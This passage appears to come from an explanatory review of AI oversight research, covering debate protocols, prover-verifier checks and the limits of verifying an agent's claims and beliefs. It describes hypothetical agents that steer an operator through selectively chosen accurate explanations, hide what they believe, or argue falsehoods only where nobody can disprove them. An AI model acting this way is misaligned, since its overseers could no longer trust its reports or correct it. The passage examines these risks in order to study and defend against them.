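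An agent that explains patches has even more freedom. It could justify a hundred safe patches with accurate explanations that often mention real faults in one supplier's software. The operator would be right to approve every patch, but she would form an opinion of the supplier from evidence the agent had selected, and checking the patches would not reveal the selection.

Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it or changes her mind. Their analysis therefore shows that the protocol allows this kind of influence, but not that people would be swayed by it. As a partial remedy, they propose that the second debater look for small deviations that persist over several rounds, though this gives the judge more work.

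### The claim and the agent's belief

These methods test the claim but not whether the agent believes it. Zhang and colleagues' limit on false acceptance holds even if the agent is dishonest, because the operator relies only on the records. For the same reason, even when a schedule passes every check, she learns little about what the agent believed when writing it. Similarly, an agent can produce a safe patch that it thinks is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues state that their protocol does not elicit latent knowledge, meaning what an AI represents but may not report.

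Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate checking a solution from learning how the model reached it. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the researchers had copies of the same model defend both statements. A participant who accepted the true statement learned something about Frontier, but not whether the copy defending it believed it. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study chose their own positions, which might be closer to their beliefs, but nobody examined whether they were.

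Checks can still support a conclusion about an agent's competence. If an agent makes a thousand difficult claims and nearly all of them pass, it probably isn't guessing. The operator has reason to think it represents the facts or has access to a source that does. But she can't tell whether it will report those facts when she can't check its claims and a false one would serve it better.

### Questions without an agreed check

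Suppose an operator asks an agent how much a company owes to people who will live centuries from now. Philosophers disagree about the answer and about what would settle it, so the operator has no records to consult and no test known to rule out false answers. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments like this one, and Kirchner and colleagues' method requires problems with known answers.

Training the agent on philosophers' ratings of its arguments would have the same weakness as training on any other kind of approval. With a formal proof, a program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to judge whether the premises are true, and disagreements in moral philosophy are often about the premises. Debate might expose a weak premise, but researchers couldn't measure whether the debate made judges more accurate.

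A proposal from July 2026 would train AI systems to be good at making correct arguments and bad at persuading people of incorrect ones. People would rate the system's arguments as usual, but if they approved one that was provably wrong, training would penalise the system instead of rewarding it. A wrong argument would therefore bring a larger penalty if it was convincing. The reward for Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover also depended on both correctness and persuasion. The proposal's author thinks it probably wouldn't work and is unsure whether it would reduce or increase risk.

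The penalty applies only where someone can prove an argument wrong, but it is meant to change how the system argues where nobody can. A system that never argues persuasively for a falsehood would earn the same reward as one that does so only when nobody could prove it wrong, just as the direct translator and the human simulator score equally on perfect labels. To tell these systems apart, an operator would have to count how often people accept each system's false arguments about philosophy, and philosophers don't agree on which arguments are false.
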